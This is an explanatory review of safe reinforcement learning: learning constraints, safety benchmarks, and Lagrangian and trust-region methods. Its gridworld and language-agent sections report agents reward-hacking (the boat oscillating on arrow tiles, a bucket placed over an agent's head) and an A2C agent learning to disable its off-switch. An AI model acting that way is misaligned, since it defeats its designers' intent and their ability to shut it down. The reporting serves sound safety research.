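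In every row, the user must at least be able to recognise the harm. Building a detector for harm is often easier than describing safe behaviour, but the detector can also be wrong. For example, a bumper switch registers a collision with a wall but not a cyclist who swerves to avoid the robot.

### Learning the requirement from demonstrations

Some requirements are hard to write down, even for people who follow them. An experienced driver, for example, avoids certain slopes but can't say exactly which ones would tip the vehicle over. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the method as inferring such implicit constraints from an expert's demonstrations.

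When an expert passes up reward, an unstated constraint may be the reason. If a driver never takes a shortcut across a field that would save ten minutes, the field may be unsafe to cross. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this idea to generate trajectories that are probably unsafe, then looks for a map of forbidden cells consistent with both these trajectories and the safe demonstrations.

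Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extended the approach to systems whose dynamics are unknown. Their method fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward than the expert's, the method treats it as a likely violation of the constraint. They prove that this inference is correct if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact. A second part of the training checks that the learned constraint explains why the expert's actions were the best available.

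In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.43 for the best earlier method tested. The comparison marked the same 15% of the map as forbidden for every method, but a user who did not know the requirement would have to choose that share. In one maze, a planner using the learned map spent 9.3% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 20.9% using the earlier method's map. Even with the true map, it spent 6.0% of its time there, because the controller cut across corners.

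On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to that earlier method, which also had access to potentially unsafe data. It did not eliminate violations on any of the robots. It also needs to know the expert's reward. This is a demanding assumption, since a driver who avoids the field because the road is prettier would look exactly like one who avoids it because the field is dangerous. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by grouping demonstrators with similar preferences and learning those preferences together with the constraints they share.

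*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In each demonstration, a person steered with a keyboard and incurred no safety cost. The paper's method, SafeQIL, adds a classifier to SAC that estimates whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL adds a penalty and discourages the algorithm from valuing any action more highly than a comparable demonstrated one.

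| Task | Person (return / cost) | Plain SAC (return / cost) | SafeQIL (return / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL was safer than plain SAC on every task, but on three of the four it earned less than the human demonstrator and caused harm that the demonstrator avoided entirely. More data didn't fix this, and nearly all the methods generally did worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, so that similar states came with conflicting actions. SafeQIL also produces a policy without an explicit constraint that the user could use in a filter or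 a test.

Even a perfectly learned constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, the method recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures. A careful driver never hits a tree and never drives towards one too fast to stop, so both are absent from the demonstrations and the method can't separate them. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, the learned forbidden region was larger when the car was less agile.

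This helps a filter on the same vehicle, because a filter has to act before failure becomes inevitable. It causes problems when the constraint is used on a different vehicle. A constraint learned from a sluggish van would make a nimble robot needlessly cautious. A constraint learned from the nimble robot would cover little more than the trees, so a filter that blocked only those states would make the van brake too late.

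### Learning the requirement from warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tried an even simpler source of information, a warning that an action was dangerous, with no explanation. The learner was a language model with fixed weights. The tests included five AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles in which the visible reward can conflict with a hidden measure of what the designer wants. The model planned a series of moves, received one bit per step, and rewrote its own short list of rules after every three episodes. Each experiment had three such rounds.

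In one puzzle, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner, which earns a visible score of 45 but a hidden score of 35. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and scores 43 on both. With warnings, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) typically found the longer route and wrote a rule that the box was dangerous to enter from the north and safe from the west. Across all five puzzles, it received a median of zero warnings in the final round.

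Without the warnings, rewriting the rules could do harm. In a boat-racing puzzle, the model started with a safe route and a hidden score of 20. It then revised its rules to earn more reward, and in the median run its hidden score fell to −10.

False alarms did less damage than one might expect. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average. It fell by 59% in the worst puzzle, and in another the effect of noise was erratic. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more damage, since the model can't recover a missing warning by filtering.

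A person can read and correct the written rules, which is an advantage over SafeQIL. An engineer would still have to turn them into a detector before a PPO policy or a filter could use them. The rules also cover only dangers that have already set off a warning, so getting the first rules on real equipment means accepting accidents or near misses.

### Harms the requirement leaves out

Suppose the requirement for the box puzzle is that the agent must never walk into a wall. A filter that enforces this requirement will let the agent push the box into the corner, and a thousand test runs will show no violations. Both results are correct, because pushing the box into the corner doesn't break the requirement. If the test also ranks policies by visible score, the harmful policy will rank higher, 45 to 43.

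A stricter limit or a mathematical proof of compliance doesn't change this, because neither covers the box. A requirement can even move harm to where nobody measures it. If the requirement limits only collisions on the road, retraining may teach the delivery robot to use the pavement. Someone has to notice the problem, add it to the requirement, and test the policy again, because the policy passed its earlier test under a different requirement.

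## Measuring how ordinary algorithms behave

Once the safety requirement is expressed as a number, an engineer can train an ordinary algorithm with no protection and measure how far it exceeds the limit. Researchers have done this since at least 2017, first on grids of at most 100 cells and now on simulated robots. Unprotected algorithms usually exceed the limit, often by a wide margin. The margin depends heavily on the task and on how much the agent has learned.

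### The gridworlds of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the nine small worlds from which Gallego later took the box and boat-racing puzzles. In most of them, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each world also has the hidden score that Gallego used, called performance in the paper. This score differs from the reward in five worlds. In the other four, the two are identical and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a layout that changes after training.

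Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, and A2C, which like PPO learns from fresh data collected by the current policy. They trained each algorithm 20 times for one million steps, changing only the random seed between runs. They then dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was sometimes unstable. This is reasonable for studying what a successful reward maximiser does, but it would be bad practice in a test before release, where the worst runs matter most.

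In four of the five worlds with a separate performance score, both algorithms earned high reward but performed badly. The boat race gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, so both agents moved back and forth instead of completing laps. In a garden where the reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, each agent put a bucket over its head, which made every plant look watered. In the fifth world, A2C learned to press a button that disables its off-switch, while Rainbow neither sought nor avoided being switched off.

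In the lava world, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Rainbow's average test return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, while a good run scores about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

In another environment, the agent crosses an island to reach a goal and is destroyed if it enters the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The agent could read its distance to the nearest water at every step, but neither algorithm had a way to treat that distance as a constraint.

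### Whether the test was unfair

Leike and colleagues note that the algorithms "were not designed with these problems in mind". The tomato garden is an unfair way to compare algorithms, because the reward does not distinguish the bucket from a clever sprinkler, and a better reward maximiser would only find the bucket sooner. Leike and colleagues reply that they designed it this way deliberately, to show what a faulty reward looks like in practice and because they want agents that follow the spirit of a reward. The result is also useful to someone choosing an algorithm, who needs to know what will happen if the reward has a gap, whoever is to blame for it.

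The complaint doesn't apply to the lava world, where reward and performance agree. But the agents had trained on only one map, so the test mostly measures how well a network generalizes from a single map to a second. Leike and colleagues deliberately excluded training on many maps because the moved bridge would then no longer have been new to the agents, but practitioners can and should train that way.

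Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the same nine worlds to four language models from 2025, without training the models on them. All four nearly solved the island world. The moved bridge was still the hardest of the worlds where reward and performance agree, with average scores from −6.5 down to −54.7. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps instead of 100, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of 2017. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on the visible reward, the gap between reward and performance widened. These models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding routine quickly, and they settled into it before discovering the safe one.

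Qwen3-235B-Thinking got one of the best scores in that study by accident. It scored 41 out of about 40 on the off-switch world's performance measure because it misidentified the tile that shuts it down as an object to collect and walked onto it.

### Plain PPO on simulated robots

The gridworlds isolate one problem at a time, but we can learn little from them about machines with momentum and joints. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and each cost is an average over 128 test episodes.

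Plain PPO met the limit on two of the eight tasks at level 1, one at level 2 and none at level 3. PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward at a fixed weight of 1 met it on seven tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3. A constraint-aware version of PPO, which adjusts the weight during training, met it on seven tasks at level 1 and all eight at levels 2 and 3. The table gives reward and cost at level 1.

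| Task at level 1 | Plain PPO (reward / cost) | PPO with a fixed penalty | PPO with an adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 36.6 / 100.4 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 127.0 / 45.0 | 103.8 / 11.9 | 89.9 / 25.3 |
| Push a block to a goal | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 26.6 / 17.6 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 205.9 / 84.8 | 82.6 / 19.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 |
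| Humanoid under a speed limit | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,221 / 1.0 | 2,443 / 12.0 |
| Humanoid under a low ceiling | 5,230 / 20.2 | 3,874 / 15.0 | 2,793 / 6.4 |
| Six-legged robot, two feet kept raised | 16.8 / 59.5 | 8.6 / 23.0 | 15.5 / 9.6 |
| Two-legged robot on a path with hazards | 8,262 / 15.0 | 7,164 / 7.8 | 8,974 / 16.6 |

The fixed penalty has the same problem that the delivery robot's designer had. A weight of 1 was much too strong for the humanoid under a speed limit, which incurred only 1 of the 25 units of cost it was allowed and lost more than half the reward. The same weight was far too weak for the block-pushing robot, whose cost was six times the limit.

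Plain PPO stayed within the cost limit on two level 1 tasks, but Tomilin and colleagues point out that the limit isn't binding there, since a policy that ignores cost ends up within it anyway. That isn't true of every ordinary algorithm, because when they ran plain SAC on four level 1 tasks, it exceeded the limit on all of them, including the low-ceiling task, where PPO had stayed within it.

On some tasks, plain PPO's reward is far below what an algorithm could earn by ignoring safety. At level 2 of the goal-reaching task, PPO earned a reward of 30.0 at a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS, a constraint-aware algorithm, earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. One possible reason is that level 2 adds solid obstacles, so a robot that keeps hitting them also loses time. Level 1 has only hazards that the robot can drive through. In one plotted episode there, PPO drove straight across them and reached 33 goals,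 while another constraint-aware algorithm went around most of them and reached 31.

The constraint-aware algorithms also fail in some cases, and none was best in every case. With the adjusted penalty, the six-legged robot at level 3 had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0, so it was safe but did not do its task. An ordinary hyperparameter could also matter more than the choice of safety method. Lowering PPO's clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three constraint-aware variants on the block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, while cost stayed close to the limit.

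Tomilin and colleagues also approximated the case of a user who already has an unsafe policy. They trained plain PPO at level 3 for half the available steps, then used the resulting network as the starting point for constraint-aware training. This helped the two-legged robot on the hazardous path, where training from scratch had produced overcautious policies. On the arm task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit after retraining. Starting from an ordinary policy can therefore help, but it can also leave unsafe behavior that is hard to remove.

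### When a low cost means that nothing was learned

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) included two unprotected algorithms, PPO and MPO, in a comparison on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. MPO is another general-purpose algorithm, which reuses stored data. The limit was again 25, but training lasted only one million steps, with five seeds. PPO and MPO each met the limit on two of the eight tasks.

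On the speed-limit tasks for the four-legged and humanoid robots, PPO had costs of 1.4 and 1.3. Its rewards were 45 and 506, while the best safe method earned 2,779 and 5,549. PPO's costs were low because its robots had barely learned to move, so they rarely exceeded the limit. In *CRAX*, with 500 times as much training and a somewhat different task, PPO's humanoid learned to run and its cost was 1,153. Judged early in training and by cost alone, PPO would have looked safe for humanoids.

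MPO met the limit on a car-circling task, but its reward was only 1.1, compared with 35 for PPO, so this success also seems to mean little. Its humanoid result is better evidence, with a reward of 2,395 and a cost of 1.2. On the simulated cheetah running task, its reward of 8,654 was by far the highest of any method listed, but its cost was 979. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so it was speeding almost the whole time.

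### What a final average leaves out

The percentage of tasks on which a method is "safe" doesn't show how badly it fails on the rest. On the level 1 tasks in *CRAX*, P3O, one of the constraint-aware algorithms, was safe on 62% and plain PPO on 25%. These percentages greatly understate the difference between the two. P3O's three failures had costs of 25.2, 26.7 and 29.0, while PPO's six ranged from 45 to 1,153.

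The number of seeds also affects how precise the results are. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and checked how precise the results would have been with fewer. With three seeds, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score, and with five it was about 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more precise than they were. Papadopoulos and Vouros used three seeds in their tests of SafeQIL.

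A final score also omits harm done during training. On the humanoid speed task, all four constraint-aware methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. On average, P3O exceeded the limit of 25 per episode by more than 25. The run contained at least 250,000 episodes, so the total excess was roughly six million units of cost, none of which appears in the final table. On a real robot, that would rule the method out, as the first hundred entries into the water would have in the island example.

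The average can also hide very bad runs. When Tetteh and Fleming compared standard constraint-aware algorithms on navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. *CRAX* gives no such figure for plain PPO, and its total cost doesn't show how many accidents happened. On the goal-reaching task, the cost of driving into a hazard rises as the robot gets closer to the centre, so a total of 25 could come from one long stay or from dozens of grazes. A user who cares about single collisions has to count them in the individual episodes.

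### Hazards the agent can and cannot see

In *CRAX*, the navigating robots have simulated lidar that detects nearby hazards, so a policy trained with plain PPO has the information it needs to avoid them. It fails to do so because the reward does not depend on hazards.

Nor does the harm always buy anything. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and Vouros, plain PPO earned 11.7 on the button-pressing task at a cost of 460 with one set of training settings and 432 with another. The human demonstrators earned 14.1 at no cost. The hazards were avoidable, then, and a policy that avoided them could have scored higher. (A person watching the screen may see more than the robot's sensors report, so the comparison is a little generous to the person.)

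Results are worse when the agent has to find the hazards in camera images. Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and three constraint-aware algorithms on 64-by-64-pixel images. On five of the eight tasks, none of them learned a meaningful policy. On the other three, they earned less reward than with direct sensor readings, and the constraint-aware methods had more trouble staying within the limit. Safety results measured with lidar are therefore optimistic for a robot that has only a camera.

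If the observations contain no trace of a hazard, a larger penalty can't teach the agent to react to it. A delivery robot with only a forward camera could learn to avoid streets where cyclists tend to hit it from behind, but not to dodge a particular cyclist. Before we blame the algorithm for a policy that fails a benchmark, it is worth checking whether the sensors could have revealed the danger.

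### From the simulator to the machine

All the costs above come from simulators. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tests how well such figures carry over to a physical robot arm, using three policies trained by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Each policy ran 30 times in each of four settings, both in simulation and on the arm. Success rates in simulation were strongly correlated with those on the arm (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

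The simulator revealed the kinds of accident that could happen in reality but was poor at predicting how often they would happen. One policy, for example, opened a drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and in reality. Thirty runs give a noisy estimate of any rate, which would weaken a correlation, but the success rates came from the same runs and agreed well between simulation and reality.

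*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that a robot that stays within a force limit in simulation may exceed it on real hardware, because contact physics, sensor noise and motor limits differ from the simulator's. The robot may still place objects accurately, so a success rate doesn't reveal the change.

Violation rates sometimes transfer from simulation to real robots. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, a wheeled robot's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% over 500 real trials, but its safety rate barely moved, from 99.1% to 99.2%. That policy had trained under a limit on its worst episodes and kept a wide distance from obstacles, and the laboratory matched the simulated layout. Plain PPO has no constraint that would make it keep such a distance. If it learns to pass a centimetre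 from a hazard in simulation, a centimetre of sensor error can cause a collision on the real robot.

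## Retraining with the requirement in the objective

The most common way to fix an algorithm that ignores cost is to retrain it with cost added to the objective, using a weight that changes during training. This is the Lagrangian method, an old technique from constrained optimisation that needs little new code. PPO's adjusted penalty in the *CRAX* tests uses this method.

### A weight that follows the budget

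The method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $J_C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost, d is the budget, and λ is the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training alternates between two steps. The ordinary algorithm improves the policy while λ stays fixed, and then the average cost of the latest episodes moves λ:

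$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

The learning rate η sets how fast the weight reacts. λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

*Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the SafePO software library, uses a budget of 25, a starting λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and an example cost of 50. The formula gives a new λ of 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. The table continues the example with invented costs. Its last column follows one action that earns 1 more reward than the policy's average and causes 1 more unit of cost. SafePO combines the two numbers as $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$, and PPO makes the action more likely if the result is positive.

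| Batch of episodes | Average cost | λ after the update | Combined value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.876 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.226 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.226 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.876 | 0.07 |

After four batches, PPO is once again learning to take the harmful action. (SafePO's code actually passes the excess cost through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Its first update would raise λ by about 0.035 whether the cost was 50 or 500.)

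An engineer can do this outside the learning algorithm by having the environment return the reward minus λ times the cost and changing λ between batches. But PPO's estimate of future reward then goes out of date whenever λ changes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore trains separate estimators for reward and cost, which requires editing the algorithm. DQN and SAC also need a small edit because they reuse old steps. Their memory should store reward and cost separately, or the rewards for old steps will be based on an old λ.

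OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, calls the Lagrangian method "just a minor change" to PPO. The library has Lagrangian versions of six algorithms, including PPO, SAC and TD3. The same page advertises that the method "turns unsafe algorithm to a safe one", but the evidence better supports the limitations it then lists: overshoot, settings that differ from task to task, and tasks on which the method may not work.

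### Why the cost swings around the limit

In the table, λ peaks when the cost has already come down to 25. λ is a running total of past excesses, so it can't start to fall until the policy has been under budget for a while, and by then the policy has become too cautious. As λ falls, the cost climbs back through the limit, so λ is at its lowest just when a high weight is needed. Control engineers call this kind of update integral control, and Stooke and colleagues point out that it typically oscillates. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

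Their remedy adds two terms to the running total $I_k$:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

$\Delta_k$ is the current excess over the budget, and $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or 0 if the cost fell. The user chooses the three K constants. With $K_I$ at 0.035, $K_P$ at 0.02 and $K_D$ at 0, the costs in the table would give λ values of about 1.38, 1.43, 1.23 and 0.68. λ is now falling when the cost reaches 25. In four environments, the $K_P$ term reduced the total violation over training for every value of $K_I$ below 0.1. A very large $K_I$ also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the policy earned less.

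Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that the three-term version still oscillates and is highly sensitive to its constants. Their replacement estimates how far the changing policy is pushing the cost and corrects for it, which cut the rate of violations by up to 74%. It also starts with a budget equal to the untrained policy's cost and tightens it gradually, so it deliberately allows violations early in training. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), giving each state its own λ makes the oscillation worse, partly because a network that predicts λ may also penalise safe states near a hazard.

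Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with two cost limits each, for 35 million steps and with ten seeds. With the simple update for λ, the average final cost was above the limit in 4 of the 16 cases, and never by more than 2.8 units. With the three-term version, it was above the limit in 7 cases, and in one it reached 27.5 against a limit of 10. This is hardly a test of the idea from Stooke and colleagues, however, because Spoor and colleagues set $K_P$ to 0.0001, thousands of times smaller than the 0.25 and 1 used in the main experiments of 2020, and tried no other value.

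I would not read much into the ranking, but the failures to meet the limit matter whichever update a user picks. The averages hide differences between seeds, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual policies that break it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. That would sacrifice a lot of reward on tasks where reward falls steeply as cost is reduced.

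### Training itself has no protection

λ rises only after the policy has caused too much harm, so on a real machine the accidents are the training signal. The mathematics makes this worse, because proofs that the method converges have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many unsafe policies before the weight takes full effect.

When Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000 on two simple tasks, the agents kept to the limit but earned much less reward. The researchers argue that a high starting value would not be enough in general, and their simulated four-legged robot shows why. Trained with the Lagrangian method, it stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 updates because it could not yet run. Then it learned to run, and the cost rose faster than λ could adjust.

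*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports the same order of events in an industrial example. The simulated controller at first followed electricity demand closely but broke its temperature limits, and it learned to respect them as the penalty weights grew. The finished controller had fewer violations than versions trained with fixed penalties, which is a good result in simulation. Training this way on a real power plant would be alarming, because the plant would exceed its temperature limits early in training.

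### Choosing each step so that the budget holds

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every intermediate policy within budget. It builds on trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far the policy may move in one update. CPO adds a limit on predicted cost to each update. If Δ is the change in the network's parameters, the step solves

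$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta$$

The vectors g and b contain the rates at which reward and cost change with each parameter, and c is the current cost minus the budget. The matrix H measures how much a parameter change alters the policy's behaviour, and δ is the largest change in behaviour allowed.

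Suppose a policy has two parameters and each update can move them a total distance of at most 1. Reward rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and 4 per unit of the second. Cost rises by 10 per unit of the second and does not depend on the first. The policy's current cost is 22, and the limit is 25.

- TRPO, which ignores cost, takes the step (0.6, 0.8). Reward rises by 5 and cost reaches 30.
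- CPO may move the second parameter by at most 0.3, so it takes the step (0.95, 0.3). Reward rises by about 4.1 and cost reaches exactly 25.
- If the cost had been 40, no permitted step could bring it down to 25. CPO then makes a recovery step, (0, −1), which lowers cost as far as possible to 30 and gives up 4 units of reward.

These predictions come from linear approximations, so CPO also tests each proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary. In simulated running and gathering tasks, CPO held the cost close to the limit through most of training, while a Lagrangian version of the same trust-region algorithm frequently over- or under-corrected. Some of that accuracy came from a safety margin, because in most of the tasks CPO added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

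The proven guarantee is much weaker than the experiments. After an update from a policy within budget, the expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows 140 units above the budget. But if a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the theorem has ruled out nothing.

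Someone who wants to keep PPO can't use CPO, but that may not be much of a disadvantage. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO when Ray and colleagues compared them in Safety Gym.

### When the budget is zero

For a collision with a person, the only sensible budget is zero, and both approaches fail with that budget. Cost is never negative, so a policy can't be under a budget of zero, and λ can never go down. CPO can keep the robot away from its goal. If the goal is in a room that also contains a hazard, and the robot still sometimes drives into the hazard, the quickest way to reduce cost is to stay out of the room. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proves for a small problem of this kind that CPO will never raise the probability of entering the room, so the robot doesn't learn the safe way to the goal.

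Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible in one step, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the rest of the step to increase reward. In the two-parameter example with a cost of 40, the ideal version of this update lowers cost by 7.5 instead of 10, but lowers reward by only 1 instead of 4. They prove that repeating the ideal update leads to zero cost, where that is possible, and to the highest reward any zero-cost policy can earn. The proof assumes finitely many states and exact calculations. It does not cover harm during training, which they rely on simulators to handle.

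SB-TRPO was tested against ten other constrained algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every algorithm had a cost limit of 0 and ran for 20 million steps with five seeds. On three tasks, at least 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no cost. The other four were much harder. The table gives the share of episodes without cost, followed by the average reward.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
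|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot pushes a box | 79% / 0.43 | 77% / −1.6 | 59% / −0.47 |
| Car pushes a box | 71% / 0.53 | 93% / −1.4 | 65% / −0.2 |
| Simple robot reaches goals | 68% / 2.4 | 86% / −1.5 | 47% / 2.8 |
| Car reaches goals | 66% / 2.1 | 82% / −0.89 | 45% / 2.6 |

CPO was usually safer but did nothing useful. SB-TRPO balanced safety and performance better, but its car still broke the rule in a third of its episodes, far from the budget of zero. It didn't do the task very well either. Another method, CUP, earned 6.1 on the car's goal task by ignoring most of the danger (only 15% of its episodes were free of cost). Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates hold back all the methods, and they recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

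### Outside robotics

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots moving around hazards. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead provides nine industrial planning environments, including generator scheduling, stock control, blending of raw materials and factory scheduling. Many of the decisions are on-or-off choices, and a constraint violation may appear only several steps after the action that caused it. The researchers ran eight constrained algorithms with a cost budget of 25 and compared the results with the best achievable reward, calculated by an exact optimisation program.

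In five of the eight cases in the main comparison, at least one algorithm kept to the budget and came within 35% of the best reward. None did in blending or the two forms of factory scheduling. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the budget most often, in five cases, followed by CPO in four, SAC with a multiplier in two, and DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, in one. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that algorithms that reuse old data estimate the cost of policies they no longer follow. If so, adding a multiplier to SAC or TD3 is riskier than adding it to an algorithm that uses fresh data. They did not test the Lagrangian version of PPO.

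These results are hard to compare with the robot results for two reasons. The factory environments correct impossible actions and add a cost for the correction, so a high cost partly reflects bad proposals rather than accidents. And in the deterministic cases, the exact program found the best plan while respecting every constraint, so anyone with a model that good may not need reinforcement learning.

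### Keeping the solver and changing the problem

Some methods keep the learning algorithm and change the problem it solves. The simplest adds a penalty with a fixed weight to the reward, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the cost limit. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments with a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to massive costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to get any reward. Spoor and colleagues trained 250 policies per task to test 25 fixed weights, and the weights they chose from the results still led to costs above the limit in 7 of 16 cases.

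The weight is easier to choose when the penalty applies only to the excess over the budget rather than to the whole cost. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) shows that penalising the excess solves the original constrained problem if the weight is at least as large as the ideal λ. For the delivery robot, the ideal λ is 60, so if only the part of the crash rate above 0.005 is penalised, any weight over 60 makes the half-and-half mixture of routes the best policy. But the excess depends on the average over many trips, which no single step's reward can express, so the user has to edit PPO's loss function.

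#### Putting the remaining budget in the state

If the limit applies to each run and not to the average, an environment wrapper is enough. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. The agent receives its normal reward until the budget runs out, and then a large fixed penalty at every step. Any ordinary algorithm can train on this problem, and the agent can learn to take risks early in a run and act carefully when little budget is left.

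In theory, the method guarantees that as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy for the new problem stays within budget on every run, with probability 1, provided that some policy can. In practice the penalty is finite and training doesn't find the best policy, so the earlier trade-off between the size of the penalty and the probability of staying within budget returns. Sootla and colleagues have shown the method with neural networks on simulated control tasks, so it extends beyond toy problems, but the guarantee does not. A network built for the original observations must also be modified to take the extra input.

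The method can be stricter than the user intended. If the limit is 0.005 crashes per trip, one crash is two hundred times the limit, so the delivery robot would have to take the safe route every time.

#### Exploring once, then choosing the weights

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) builds on a reward-free solver, which explores an environment without any reward and can afterwards compute a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward the user supplies. The method explores once, then repeatedly picks weights for reward and cost, uses the solver to find the best policy under those weights, and adjusts the weights according to how far that policy misses the target. The result is a random mixture of all the policies found.

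Oscillation does no harm here because the result is a mixture of policies. As the weight on crashes hovers around 60, the solver returns the fast route about half the time and the safe route the other half. Neither policy alone gives the right crash rate, but drawing one at random before each trip does. Engineers who use the Lagrangian method normally keep only the last network, which could be either the fast policy or the safe one.

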